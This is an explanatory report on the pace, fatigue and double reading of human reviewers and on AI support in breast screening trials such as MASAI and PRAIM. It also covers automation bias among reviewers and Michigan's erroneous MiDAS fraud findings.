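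Some of the lost findings were probably harmless. Most were borderline results, which fell from 6.7% of slides to 4.9%. The share of borderline results that tested positive for human papillomavirus (HPV) rose from 47.6% to 58.6%, which Elsheikh took as a sign that the screeners were under-calling real abnormalities. By these figures, HPV-positive borderline results fell only from about 3.2% to 2.9% of slides, while HPV-negative ones fell from about 3.5% to 2.0%. Hurried screeners seem to have required stronger evidence before reporting a finding, so they left out many weak findings and a few that mattered.

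Newer software may push the pace up again. The FDA has cleared an AI system for reading digital images of slides (MLO, *Hologic announces FDA-cleared digital cytology system*, 2024). Hologic, the manufacturer, claims on its product page, *Genius® Digital Diagnostics System*, that each slide counts as half a slide and takes about half as long to review as before. Even if reviews are that much faster, screeners who use the system to read more slides may not find as many abnormalities.

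### Long shifts

Evidence on fatigue comes mostly from experiments, but the review *Fatigue in radiology* covers two studies of ordinary hospital work. Ruutiainen and colleagues compared the preliminary and final readings of 8,062 images by 10 trainee radiologists on shifts of more than 10 hours. Major discrepancies, which could have affected patients, appeared in 2% of reports from the last two hours and 1% of earlier reports. Hanna and colleagues studied 2.9 million examinations and found more major discrepancies on longer shifts, on busier shifts and towards the end of shifts.

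Neither study isolates fatigue completely. Radiologists on long shifts have usually read more cases and may be hurrying to finish, and patients who arrive late in the day may be harder to diagnose. Hanna's large sample doesn't remove that problem. The cytology task force found from similar evidence that most screeners' performance declines after four hours. It asked for two 15-minute paid breaks and a half-hour lunch in every full shift, with no data entry or other work during the breaks.

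### Long sessions of mammograms

Fatigue builds up over hours, but psychologists have long believed that attention can lapse much sooner. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force found that radar operators detected fewer submarines after 30 minutes on watch and fewer aircraft after 45. N. H. Mackworth asked RAF observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance also dropped after half an hour, and he advised limiting such watches to 30 minutes. Airport baggage screeners still work under similar time limits.

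A trial in English breast screening tested this on real work. Two readers examine each woman's mammograms, normally going through a batch in the same order. If both lose concentration towards the end, they read the same women's mammograms at their least attentive. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2014) describes the plan for the trial, which reversed the order for one reader in a randomly chosen half of the batches. It ran for a year from 2012 in 46 centres and covered more than a million women. The results, published in *JAMA* in 2016, showed no gain in cancer detection.

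That result left open whether longer sessions would do harm, because the median batch held only 35 women. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) used the same data but combined batches that a reader had examined less than 20 minutes apart. They tracked the performance of 360 readers over up to 200 consecutive cases, which took most readers more than two hours. The readers had found cancer in 8,761 women, and another 2,046 were diagnosed after symptoms appeared within three years, so the researchers could count missed cancers as well as detected ones.

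Neither the number of cancers found nor the share of cancers caught changed significantly over the session, contrary to the expectation that long sessions lower detection. False alarms fell, and the share of women readers wanted to call back dropped from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.69% at the 100th case and 3.24% at the 200th. Readers also got faster, from an average of 74 seconds a case to 55.

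Taylor-Phillips and colleagues tested whether call-backs fell because the women at the end of a batch were easier cases, but call-backs also fell among readers who started from the other end. They then tested whether the trend arose because fast readers with few call-backs chose longer sessions, but it persisted among sessions of similar length. They calculated that a programme screening 2 million women a year would make 28,400 fewer unnecessary call-backs at the 200th-case rate than at the starting rate. No programme could achieve the full reduction, because some cases must always be read early in a session.

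"No significant change" is also compatible with a small decline. The study's odds ratio for detecting a cancer was 0.998 for every five extra cases, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Compounded over 100 cases, that is a fall of about 4%, with an interval from an 11% fall to a 2% rise. An earlier Norwegian study of 610,104 women and 148 radiologists found a statistically significant fall of 5% over the first 100 cases. The two studies therefore differ much less than their conclusions suggest, and both found a larger drop in false alarms. By the 100th case, the Norwegian readers made 10 fewer false call-backs and found 0.2 fewer cancers per 1,000 women, or 50 false call-backs avoided for each cancer missed. However, the Norwegian study excluded interval cancers and couldn't check whether readers had put difficult cases aside for later.

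Signal detection theory gives a way to describe the change. It separates how well reviewers can tell real cases from harmless ones (d′) from how much evidence they demand before calling a case real (c):

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity)

c = −½ × [z(sensitivity) + z(1 − specificity)]

Here specificity is the share of harmless cases that the reviewer passes, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Loss of attention lowers d′. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues concluded that mammogram readers kept roughly the same d′ over a session while c rose, so they became more reluctant to call a woman back. An organisation that counted only false alarms would see improvement, even if the higher c also made reviewers miss some real cases.

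Radar operators fare worse than radiologists, possibly because a radar signal disappears, while a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has finished with it. The readers in England also set their own pace and chose their own breaks. In a baggage-screening study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe, screeners who could stop whenever they liked within 60 minutes detected as many simulated threats as colleagues who worked for 20 minutes. Detection fell over time only when the bags came quickly.

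The researchers recommend letting readers examine up to 200 cases in a row if they wish. That seems sound for mammography, but it doesn't extend to a reviewer with a quota, who can't slow down for a hard case, or to an analyst watching live drone video, where a vehicle may leave the picture before anyone has looked at it properly. Performance over two hours of reading mammograms is also weak evidence of performance in the tenth hour of a hospital shift.

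### When real cases are rare

Almost all the mammograms in a screening programme are normal, and that alone may lead readers to miss cancers. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested this at a large teaching hospital in Boston. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with a cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists. This raised the base rate of cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an added case as out of place. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one sitting of about three hours, now knowing that they were in a study.

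The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in routine work, but only 12% of the same cancers in a test where half the cases were cancers. Their false alarm rate rose from 20% in routine work to 27% in the test, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six readers in the test, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader.

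The 30% miss rate comes from cases that Evans and colleagues chose to vary in difficulty, so it isn't the rate for breast screening in general. Some were older mammograms that another radiologist had originally passed as normal. The laboratory test also differed from the clinic in more than the base rate. A false alarm in the laboratory sent no patient for a biopsy, and the readers knew they were looking at test cases. Evans and colleagues argued that radiologists should have been more motivated with apparently real patients, which would have reduced misses in the clinic. But they couldn't run the ideal experiment, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their ordinary patients had cancer.

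Applying the signal detection formulas to these figures gives a c of about 0.2 in the clinic and −0.3 in the test. The radiologists demanded more evidence when cancers were rare, as the researchers expected. But d′ was also lower in the clinic, at about 1.4 against 1.8, which suggests that they were also worse at telling the cases apart there. The estimate is rough because there were only 50 cancers. The lower d′ could come from shorter searches in routine work, or from the extra care people take when they know they are being tested.

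The share of real cases in a flagged queue is the machine's precision, which depends partly on the base rate in the full stream. In the running example, 31% of flags are real cases, although only 1% of the stream is. The effect should therefore be weaker for these reviewers than for a radiologist who reads every mammogram. Raising the threshold increases the share of real cases in the queue further, but the machine then misses more of them.

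A very precise machine creates the opposite difficulty. If 98 flags in 100 are correct, the reviewer has to find the two that are wrong. Evans and colleagues did not test this, but if people lean towards the answer they see most often, the reviewer will approve too many flags. The same could happen in target vetting if the software is usually right, because an analyst who has approved hundreds of correctly identified vehicles has little reason to expect the next one to be a civilian truck.

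### Setting a pace for bank alerts and posts

Review times vary more for bank alerts and social media posts than for cervical slides. Jagtiani and colleagues' example assumes 15 minutes per alert rather than using a measured time. A bank can calculate its own average from the times at which analysts open and close alerts, but the average won't show how widely those times vary. An analyst may dismiss a familiar customer's cash deposit in two minutes and spend half a day tracing payments through several accounts. A target of four alerts an hour then rewards the analyst for closing the second case early. In moderation, a single daily quota for short comments and long videos would push reviewers to skim the videos.

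The slide count suggests a partial remedy, which is to weight each type of case by how long it takes. Gutierrez went further and proposed that the imaging software calculate each screener's weights from their recent reading times, within limits taken from the wider timing study. This would suit people who are naturally fast or slow. But weights based only on speed would also give more slides to someone who is fast because they look less carefully, so an organisation needs to check accuracy too.

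An organisation can test different paces on its own staff. Each reviewer works at two or three daily loads, in random order so that changes in the cases over time don't distort the comparison. The queue includes some cases with known answers. If d′ falls as the load rises, the reviewers need more time. If only c changes, they are still telling cases apart equally well, and the organisation should look at how they weigh a missed case against a false alarm.

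To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in reviewers' recall from 90% to 85%, such a test would need about 680 known real cases at each pace. If each reviewer judged one of these cases a day, a team of 20 would take about seven weeks to test each pace.

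## Using one reader, two readers or a machine as one of them

Reviewers can catch more real cases by working more slowly or by having two people judge every case, as European breast screening programmes normally do. Using two people doubles the reading, and radiologists are scarce. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) puts the UK's shortfall at 30%. Several countries are therefore testing whether software can do some of the reading.

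### Double reading and arbitration

The first reader examines four X-ray images, two of each breast, and records whether to call the woman back. The second reader does the same. If neither sees anything suspicious, the woman gets the all-clear. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a panel reviews the images, usually along with the two opinions and any earlier mammograms, and makes the final decision.

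Programmes differ in which cases they arbitrate. Of the two London centres that Warren and colleagues studied, one arbitrates only disagreements, and the other also arbitrates cases that both readers want to call back. In Germany, if either reader finds a case suspicious, both readers confer with a head radiologist (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*).

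Arbitration is necessary because a second reader adds false alarms as well as cancers. Suppose each reader misses 20% of cancers and flags 5% of healthy women, and that their mistakes are independent. The result then depends on how the programme combines their answers:

| Rule | Cancers missed | Healthy women called back |
|---|---|---|
| One reader decides | 20% | 5% |
| Call back if either reader flags | 4% | 9.75% |
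| Call back only if both flag | 36% | 0.25% |

An arbitration panel tries to keep the low miss rate of the second row without its false alarms. Among 10,000 women, 100 of them with cancer, these two readers would disagree about 32 women with cancer and about 940 without it, so the panel would have to pick out the roughly one in 30 who have cancer.

At the London centres, when both readers were human, arbitration cut the share of healthy women called back from 8.7% to 3.5%, but it also cut the share of cancers caught from 55.7% to 48.0%. Both detection rates look low because the researchers counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months of the images.

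### Why the readers' mistakes must differ

If the first reader misses a share m of cancers, and the second reader misses a share q of those same cancers, the two together miss

m × q.

When the readers are independent, q is the second reader's usual miss rate, so two readers who each miss 20% of cancers together miss 4%. If the second reader misses 60% of the cancers that the first one missed, together they miss 12%, although each still misses 20% alone. The second reading then finds 8 more cancers in every 100, instead of 16, for the same amount of work.

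Two human readers seem to miss many of the same cancers. In southern Denmark, according to *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, the first reader caught 63.7% of cancers and double reading with arbitration caught 73.9%. If the second reader had been equally good and fully independent, the pair would have missed about 13% before arbitration, but the programme missed 26%. Arbitration probably accounts for some of the gap, and some of the cancers may have been too faint for anyone to see.

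Working practices may add to the overlap. The English trial found no gain in cancer detection from having the two readers go through a batch in opposite orders, but a reader who can see a colleague's answer may lean towards it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that the second reader could see the first reader's decision in four of the five UK screening services it examined.

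Software may miss different cases than a person does. Kelly and colleagues ran a Google model on 115,973 past examinations and combined its decisions with the first human reader's. The pair caught 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, but missed 40 that the two humans had caught. Some of that advantage came from the model flagging more women, since on its own it would have called back 6.5% of them, compared with 5.5% for the first reader.

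### Five places for a machine

| Place | What happens | Effect on human readings | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | A score decides whether one or two people read the case | Removes most second readings | A low-scored cancer gets only one reader |
| Second reader | The machine's verdict replaces the second person's | Halves the readings but adds arbitration | The panel rejects cancers that only the machine found |
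| Marking | Software marks suspicious areas for the reader | None saved | Readers rely on the marks |
| Clearing alone | The lowest-scored cases get the all-clear unread | Removes all readings of those cases | Nobody can catch the machine's misses |
| Alarm | Software asks for another look after people say normal | Adds some | False alarms use up reviewers' time |

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of thirteen publications, found three main uses for AI: acting as second reader, sorting cases and marking images. Letting AI clear some cases with no human reader is an extreme form of sorting. Many systems combine several of these uses.

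### The MASAI trial

The main randomised evidence comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which a commercial system called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Readers could see the score. For scores of 8 and above they could also switch on marks over suspicious areas, but only after reading the images without them. Under the protocol, readers were to call back women in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Because Transpara both sorted examinations and marked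 suspicious areas, the trial cannot separate the effects of the two.

The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did. Before each session a radiologist rolled a die to choose which group's images to read.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
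| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False call-backs | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI-supported group needed 44.2% fewer readings, and its cancer detection rate was 29% higher (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). Only 7.2% of its examinations scored 10 and went to two readers. Radiologists called back only 38.9% of the women in the highest-scoring group, although they had been instructed to recall them.

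### Why MASAI does not show fewer interval cancers

The last three rows of the table come from Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, which reports the trial's primary outcome, the rate of interval cancers. The ratio between the groups was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

The researchers designed MASAI to test non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. The margin was 20%, so the upper end of the interval had to be below 1.20, and it was 1.18. The trial would have shown that AI-supported reading reduces interval cancers only if the whole interval had been below 1. The data fit anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, and if the true rates were equal, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one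 observed about four times in ten.

Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) presented the MASAI result as a 12% reduction in interval cancers. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, a difference of 11 women. A trial would need about 590,000 women in each group, eleven times as many as MASAI had, to have an 80% chance of confirming a true fall of that size.

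The higher sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031). But sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it rises when screening finds more cancers, even ones that would not have caused symptoms before the next round. The AI-supported group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced later anyway, and some might never have harmed the woman.

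Hernström and colleagues respond to the concern that AI support finds more harmless cancers by citing the types of cancer found. The AI-supported group had no more low-grade in situ cancers, the early kind least likely to spread, and about half of the extra in situ cancers were high-grade. But among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. Gommers and colleagues found fewer large and aggressive interval cancers in the AI-supported group, but presented those counts as descriptive. Longer follow-up would show whether earlier detection leads to fewer advanced cancers.

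### An alarm after a person says normal

The German PRAIM study, which Eisemann and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine*, used software to check radiologists' decisions. It covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software, Vara MG, tagged more than half of the examinations as normal and flagged about 1.5% as highly suspicious. If a radiologist judged one of those suspicious cases normal, a "safety net" alarm appeared with the suspect area marked, and the radiologist either changed the decision or kept it.

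In the AI-supported group of 260,739 women, the software showed the alarm 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, leading to 541 call-backs and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, but that is true only where the other reader had also judged the images normal. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alarms were correct, because finding out takes two or three years of follow-up.

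After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without, a gain of 17.6% (interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Call-back rates were about equal, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI support and 38.3 without. Before adjustment, the detection rates were closer, at 6.4 with AI support and 6.0 without, and the call-back rate was higher with AI support, at 44.5 against 38.4, so the conclusions depend heavily on the adjustment.

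The adjustment was necessary because PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and its worklist already showed them which cases the software had tagged as normal. Some read the normal cases in the AI viewer and the rest in their usual software, which had better tools for difficult images. This left more cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues changed their analysis plan and gave most weight to examinations that were about as likely to be read with the AI viewer as without it, judging by who read them and whether the software had tagged them as normal. A placebo analysis, which should show no effect, gave a difference of 0.8%, with an interval from −9.9% to 11.6%. The method cannot fully correct for choices based on factors the researchers did not record, such as how suspicious an image looked to the reader. Some of the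 researchers work for Vara, which sells the software.

In a smaller study in Aberdeen, the software flagged cases only after two human readers and any arbitration had finished. de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, report that the software flagged 1,345 of 10,889 women whom the ordinary process had cleared. Further review led to 55 call-backs and found 11 cancers, on top of the 106 that routine screening had found. Four of the 11 women had already been through arbitration.

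The Aberdeen reviewers looked at 122 alarms for each extra cancer found, compared with 11 in PRAIM. The Aberdeen threshold was much lower, and two people had already removed most of the easy cases. About 90% of the reviews took a minute or less.

De Vries and colleagues also used the data to simulate 17 other arrangements. In the one they preferred, the machine served as the second reader only when it agreed with the first reader that nothing was wrong, and the alarm was kept. This arrangement would have cut readings by 31% with one person reviewing each alarm, or by 19% with three. The simulation assumes that people would read the same way under the new arrangement.

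### Letting the machine clear cases alone

Based on PRAIM's data, leaving the examinations tagged as normal unread would remove 56.7% of readings. Radiologists in the AI-supported group sent 8,032 of these examinations to a conference, called back 1,905 women and found 20 cancers. Clearing the examinations automatically would have missed those 20 cancers, out of 1,679, and spared 1,885 women a call-back that found no cancer.

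*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports a similar result for a narrower group. Of 949 cancers found at screening, three had the lowest possible AI score of 1. Of the 305 interval cancers, 23 also scored 1, but the human readers had missed those too. The loss looks small in both countries, but an organisation that clears low-scored cases unread also stops learning from readers which of them were real.

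The same data are relevant to MASAI's rule of one reader for scores up to 9. In Norway, 69 of the cancers found at screening scored below 10, and 21 of these had been selected for further discussion by only one of the two radiologists. A single reader would probably have missed about half of those 21, or roughly 1% of the cancers found at screening. MASAI's readers found enough additional cancers to more than offset any such loss, perhaps because they also had scores and marks.

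### The machine as second reader

The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial tested replacing one of two radiologists with software in 55,581 women. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus software found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (interval 1.00 to 1.09). The review also gives a pooled figure for ScreenTrustCAD, MASAI and a Korean study, but advises against using it because the three studies tested different things.

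The British studies looked at how replacing one reader with a machine would affect arbitration. When Kelly and colleagues simulated this, ordinary readings fell by 46.4%, while arbitrations rose by 60.3%, from 7,740 to 12,408. Counting each arbitration as five ordinary readings, they estimated that reading time would fall by 32%. Cancer detection rose by about 18%, but no human panel had yet judged the machine's extra flags.

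Warren and colleagues had panels of two, drawn from 22 readers, arbitrate 8,732 cases from past examinations at two of the same services. In one arm the first two opinions came from people, and in the other Google's software replaced the second reader. Final sensitivity was 48.0% with two people and 49.2% with the software, and specificity was 96.5% and 96.8% respectively. The software arm was non-inferior on both measures, but most of the extra detection had disappeared.

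| Share of cancers flagged | Two people, before arbitration | Two people, after | Person and machine, before | Person and machine, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Found at the next screening round | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

Google's *How AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK* says that arbitration panels "occasionally overruled" the AI when it had detected a cancer. The panels dismissed nearly three-quarters of the interval cancers that had been flagged.

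The panels had reasons for overruling the software. They overruled it on 93 women with cancer whom it had correctly called back, and researchers knew the location of the cancer in 84 of them. In 36 of the 84, the software had marked the wrong place, so a panel that looked there would have found nothing. In 24 it had marked only the cancer, and in the rest it had marked additional places or missed one of several cancers. Most of the women also had earlier mammograms, which the panels could use for comparison but the software did not analyse. Of all the cases that went to arbitration, 93% were healthy women, and reviewers come to expect false alarms in such a queue.

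Warren and colleagues suggest showing readers why the software flagged an area, giving a confidence value for each mark and including earlier images in the model. They also mention sending the machine's most confident cases to further testing without arbitration. That would stop panels from overruling those flags, including the wrong ones.

The extra arbitration work also depended on local practice. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that had arbitrated only disagreements, and by 22% at the one that already arbitrated every proposed call-back. A service could therefore save many readings and still run short of the senior staff who sit on arbitration panels.

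### Objections to the MASAI result

Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, praised MASAI's size and design but noted that it tested one AI system on one type of mammography machine, in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists.

The software's results depend on the imaging equipment. Kelly and colleagues found that their software would have called back 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one from the same manufacturer. When they ran it silently at 12 London sites in 2023, with a threshold based on images from 2016, it flagged 11% to 12% of women, more than twice the first human reader's rate, and they had to reset the threshold after about two weeks. Hernström and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of software and how it was used may explain why MASAI's gain was larger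 than the 4% to 5% in two earlier studies. PRAIM partly addresses these concerns, since it included machines from five manufacturers and 119 radiologists, but it also tested only one AI product.

Sweden also calls back few women, around 2% in MASAI compared with about 4% in the German and British studies. Hernström and colleagues reply that the Swedish rate is within national benchmarks, and that a Spanish study found a similar gain in detection for women of the same age. The Spanish study had a higher call-back rate and did not reduce the reading workload.

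Of MASAI's 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years' screening experience, and 11 read over 5,000 examinations a year. Experience matters more when a programme removes the second reader from over 90% of cases. The gain in detection was 20% after the first 80,000 women and 29% in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues think readers improved further as they got used to the software, though chance could also explain some of the difference. If they are right, a service with newer staff might see less benefit at first.

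MASAI probably saved somewhat less than 44% of reading time, because the 44% figure counts readings, which differ in length. The readings it removed were second readings of low-scored examinations, which tend to be quick. In PRAIM, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others, so the normal ones made up 59% of the AI group's examinations but only about 46% of its reading time. MASAI's published totals are consistent with counting each consensus meeting as two readings. Counting each as five, as Kelly and colleagues did for arbitration, lowers the saving only to about 42%, because both groups held nearly the same number of meetings. Hernström and colleagues argue that the time saved would let radiologists do more complex work, and accept that the financial benefit depends on what the software costs.

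### Second review of bank alerts and posts

Banks and platforms also use second reviews, but mostly only when the first reviewer decides a particular way. In money-laundering work, the investigator sees only the alerts that the analyst passed on, as under the rule that both readers must flag a case. If the analyst wrongly closes 20% of real cases and the investigator wrongly closes 20% of the rest, the bank misses 36% of real cases. The second review protects innocent customers from mistaken reports, but cases the analyst wrongly closed are reviewed again only if someone samples the closed alerts.

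On platforms, the usual second review is an appeal, which starts when a user objects to a removal. If a reviewer wrongly leaves up a harmful post, its author has no reason to appeal, though other people may report it again. Neither appeals nor repeat reports give every case a fresh, independent review by a second person.

In the running example, reading all 28,800 flags twice would raise the number of reviewers needed each day from 138 to 276, before any arbitration. Giving a second reading to only 7.2% of them, the share that MASAI sent to two readers, would take about 148 reviewers. An organisation could reserve second readings for the decisions with the worst consequences, and choose the rule for combining the two readings to suit the mistake it most wants to avoid. For a threat of violence, a flag from either reviewer might be enough to act, while closing someone's account might require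 a flag from both.

Arbitration is less conclusive in moderation than in screening, because moderation has no test like a biopsy to show which reviewer was right. The arbitrator's reading of the policy usually counts as the correct answer.

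## Keeping reviewers from simply agreeing with the machine

Human review, whether by one person or two, protects people from wrong flags only when reviewers reject those flags. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, makes reviewers less likely to do so. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, researchers first described the bias in aviation and later documented it among doctors who use decision software.

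In the running example, the machine wrongly flags 19,800 harmless cases a day. A team that wrongly confirms 10% of them harms 1,980 people, and a team that confirms 80% harms 15,840, though both spend 960 hours reading. If they also confirm every real case, 82% of the first team's actions are correct, compared with 36% of the second's. If every flag were acted on without review, 31% of actions would be correct, so the second team's 138 reviewers raise that share by only five percentage points.

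### When agreement is a mistake

A reviewer who agrees with the machine may be right to do so, even against some contrary evidence. If p is the machine's precision, and L is how many times likelier the reviewer's own evidence would be in a real case than in a harmless one, the odds that a flag is correct are

p ÷ (1 − p) × L.

Suppose a bank analyst sees that a customer has often paid the same shop before, and such a history is 20 times as common in honest payments as in fraudulent ones, so L is 1/20. At the running example's precision of 31%, the chance that the flag is correct drops to about 2%, and the analyst should reject the flag. At a precision of 98%, the chance is still 71%, and holding the payment may be sensible.

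An analyst who has heard only the developer's test-set figure of 98% will confirm flags that should be rejected. That mistake comes from wrong information, and giving analysts the machine's true precision may correct it. If they know the true precision, see the evidence and still confirm such flags, automation bias is the likelier cause.

Fatigue causes errors even without a machine to agree with. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, says that readers can feel tiredness but not automation bias. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, he advises trainees to notice when they are reading faster.

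Some reviewers spot the machine's error but lack the authority to reject its decision. The EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, describes this problem in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Operators may also fear the consequences of overriding a system that later turns out to be right, or feel unqualified to challenge it. When England's exam regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm worked, so more alert advisers would have made no difference.

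To measure automation bias, an organisation can have the same people judge the same cases with and without the machine's answer. The bias is the increase in errors that match the machine's. Without the unaided judgments, nobody can tell whether reviewers made those errors because they followed the machine or because the cases were hard.

### Wrong suggestions to mammogram readers

An early and widely cited experiment lacked that comparison. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each mammogram they saw a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggested ratings were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

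| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Some of the 12 cases may have been hard for anyone, and the researchers acknowledged that they had not tested the radiologists without AI, Diagnostic Imaging reported. A machine that is wrong 30% of the time is also unusual, and radiologists who keep seeing bad suggestions may grow warier than they would be in practice.

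Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, did include an unaided reading. Ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases without software, then judged the same cases six weeks later with commercial software that marked suspicious areas. The researchers had chosen many cases that the software got wrong, including 14 cancers it had missed and 14 healthy women it had marked.

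On the missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. They wrongly suspected cancer in 79% of the healthy women when working alone and in 61% with the software's marks. The marks carried scores, and low scores may have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with marks scored 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something on it for call-back when working alone, but only two did with the software.

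So these readers deferred to the software mainly when it marked nothing. That danger arises where people review every case with the machine's marks, as in breast screening, but not where they see only flagged cases.

The eye-tracking results are weaker evidence. Readers fixed their gaze slightly less often on the missed cancers, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47 when working alone. The conference abstract and AuntMinnie's report differ on whether the shorter fixations occurred on the false alarms or on the missed cancers. Every reader worked unaided first, so changed habits or memory of the cases could have affected the second round.

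Other studies have found that software helps readers overall. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists who judged 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, were better at telling cancers from healthy cases with AI support. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) described an AI workflow in which the call-back rate rose from 9.06% to 10.4% and the share of called-back women who had cancer rose from 3.38% to 3.89%. Breast specialists showed no significant gain, so the benefit seems to go mainly to general radiologists.

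These results can be consistent with a large loss on the cases the software gets wrong. If the software misses a share m of cancers, and readers lose 32 percentage points of sensitivity on those, the software must raise their sensitivity on the remaining cancers by at least

32 × m ÷ (1 − m)

points to break even. That is 3.6 points if the software misses 10% of cancers and 17 points if it misses 35%, as it did in the test set that Taib and colleagues assembled.

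Reviewers can also defer too little. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the initial results of the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial raised concerns that radiologists agreed with the software too often when it flagged wrongly and not often enough when it flagged correctly. The British arbitration panels also rejected correct flags, dismissing most of the interval cancers flagged before arbitration.

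In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues compared people working with AI to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average the combination did worse, and the losses came mainly in tasks that required a decision. Combinations tended to do better when people alone were more accurate than the AI. Reviewers are therefore most likely to help when the machine has low precision, as in the running example. When the machine is very accurate, an organisation should check whether reviewers' rejections correct more errors than they introduce.

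### Michigan's unemployment fraud findings

Wrong decisions can survive human review for reasons other than automation bias. From October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a program called MiDAS to identify fraud in benefit claims and set penalties. Some decisions were fully automated, and staff took part in others. The agency charged more than 40,000 people with fraud over two years and billed them about five times their original benefits, including fines of 400%, according to Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*. The agency stopped the fully automated decisions in August 2015.

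IEEE Spectrum's *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System* gives the results of a later review:

| How the agency decided | Fraud findings | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported a higher figure, 93%, from an earlier review of only some of the cases. The agency's director, Dale (2023), was still citing that figure seven years later.

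In the table, staff appear to have halved the error rate, but the agency did not assign cases to the two groups at random, so staff may have handled clearer ones. The agency's interim figures also suggest that the remaining 44% has a cause other than staff deferring to the program.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that it had rechecked 14,454 cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. In 72% of the reversals, it had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in five weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned $500 in each of 13 weeks, including the eight in which they claimed benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this averaging.

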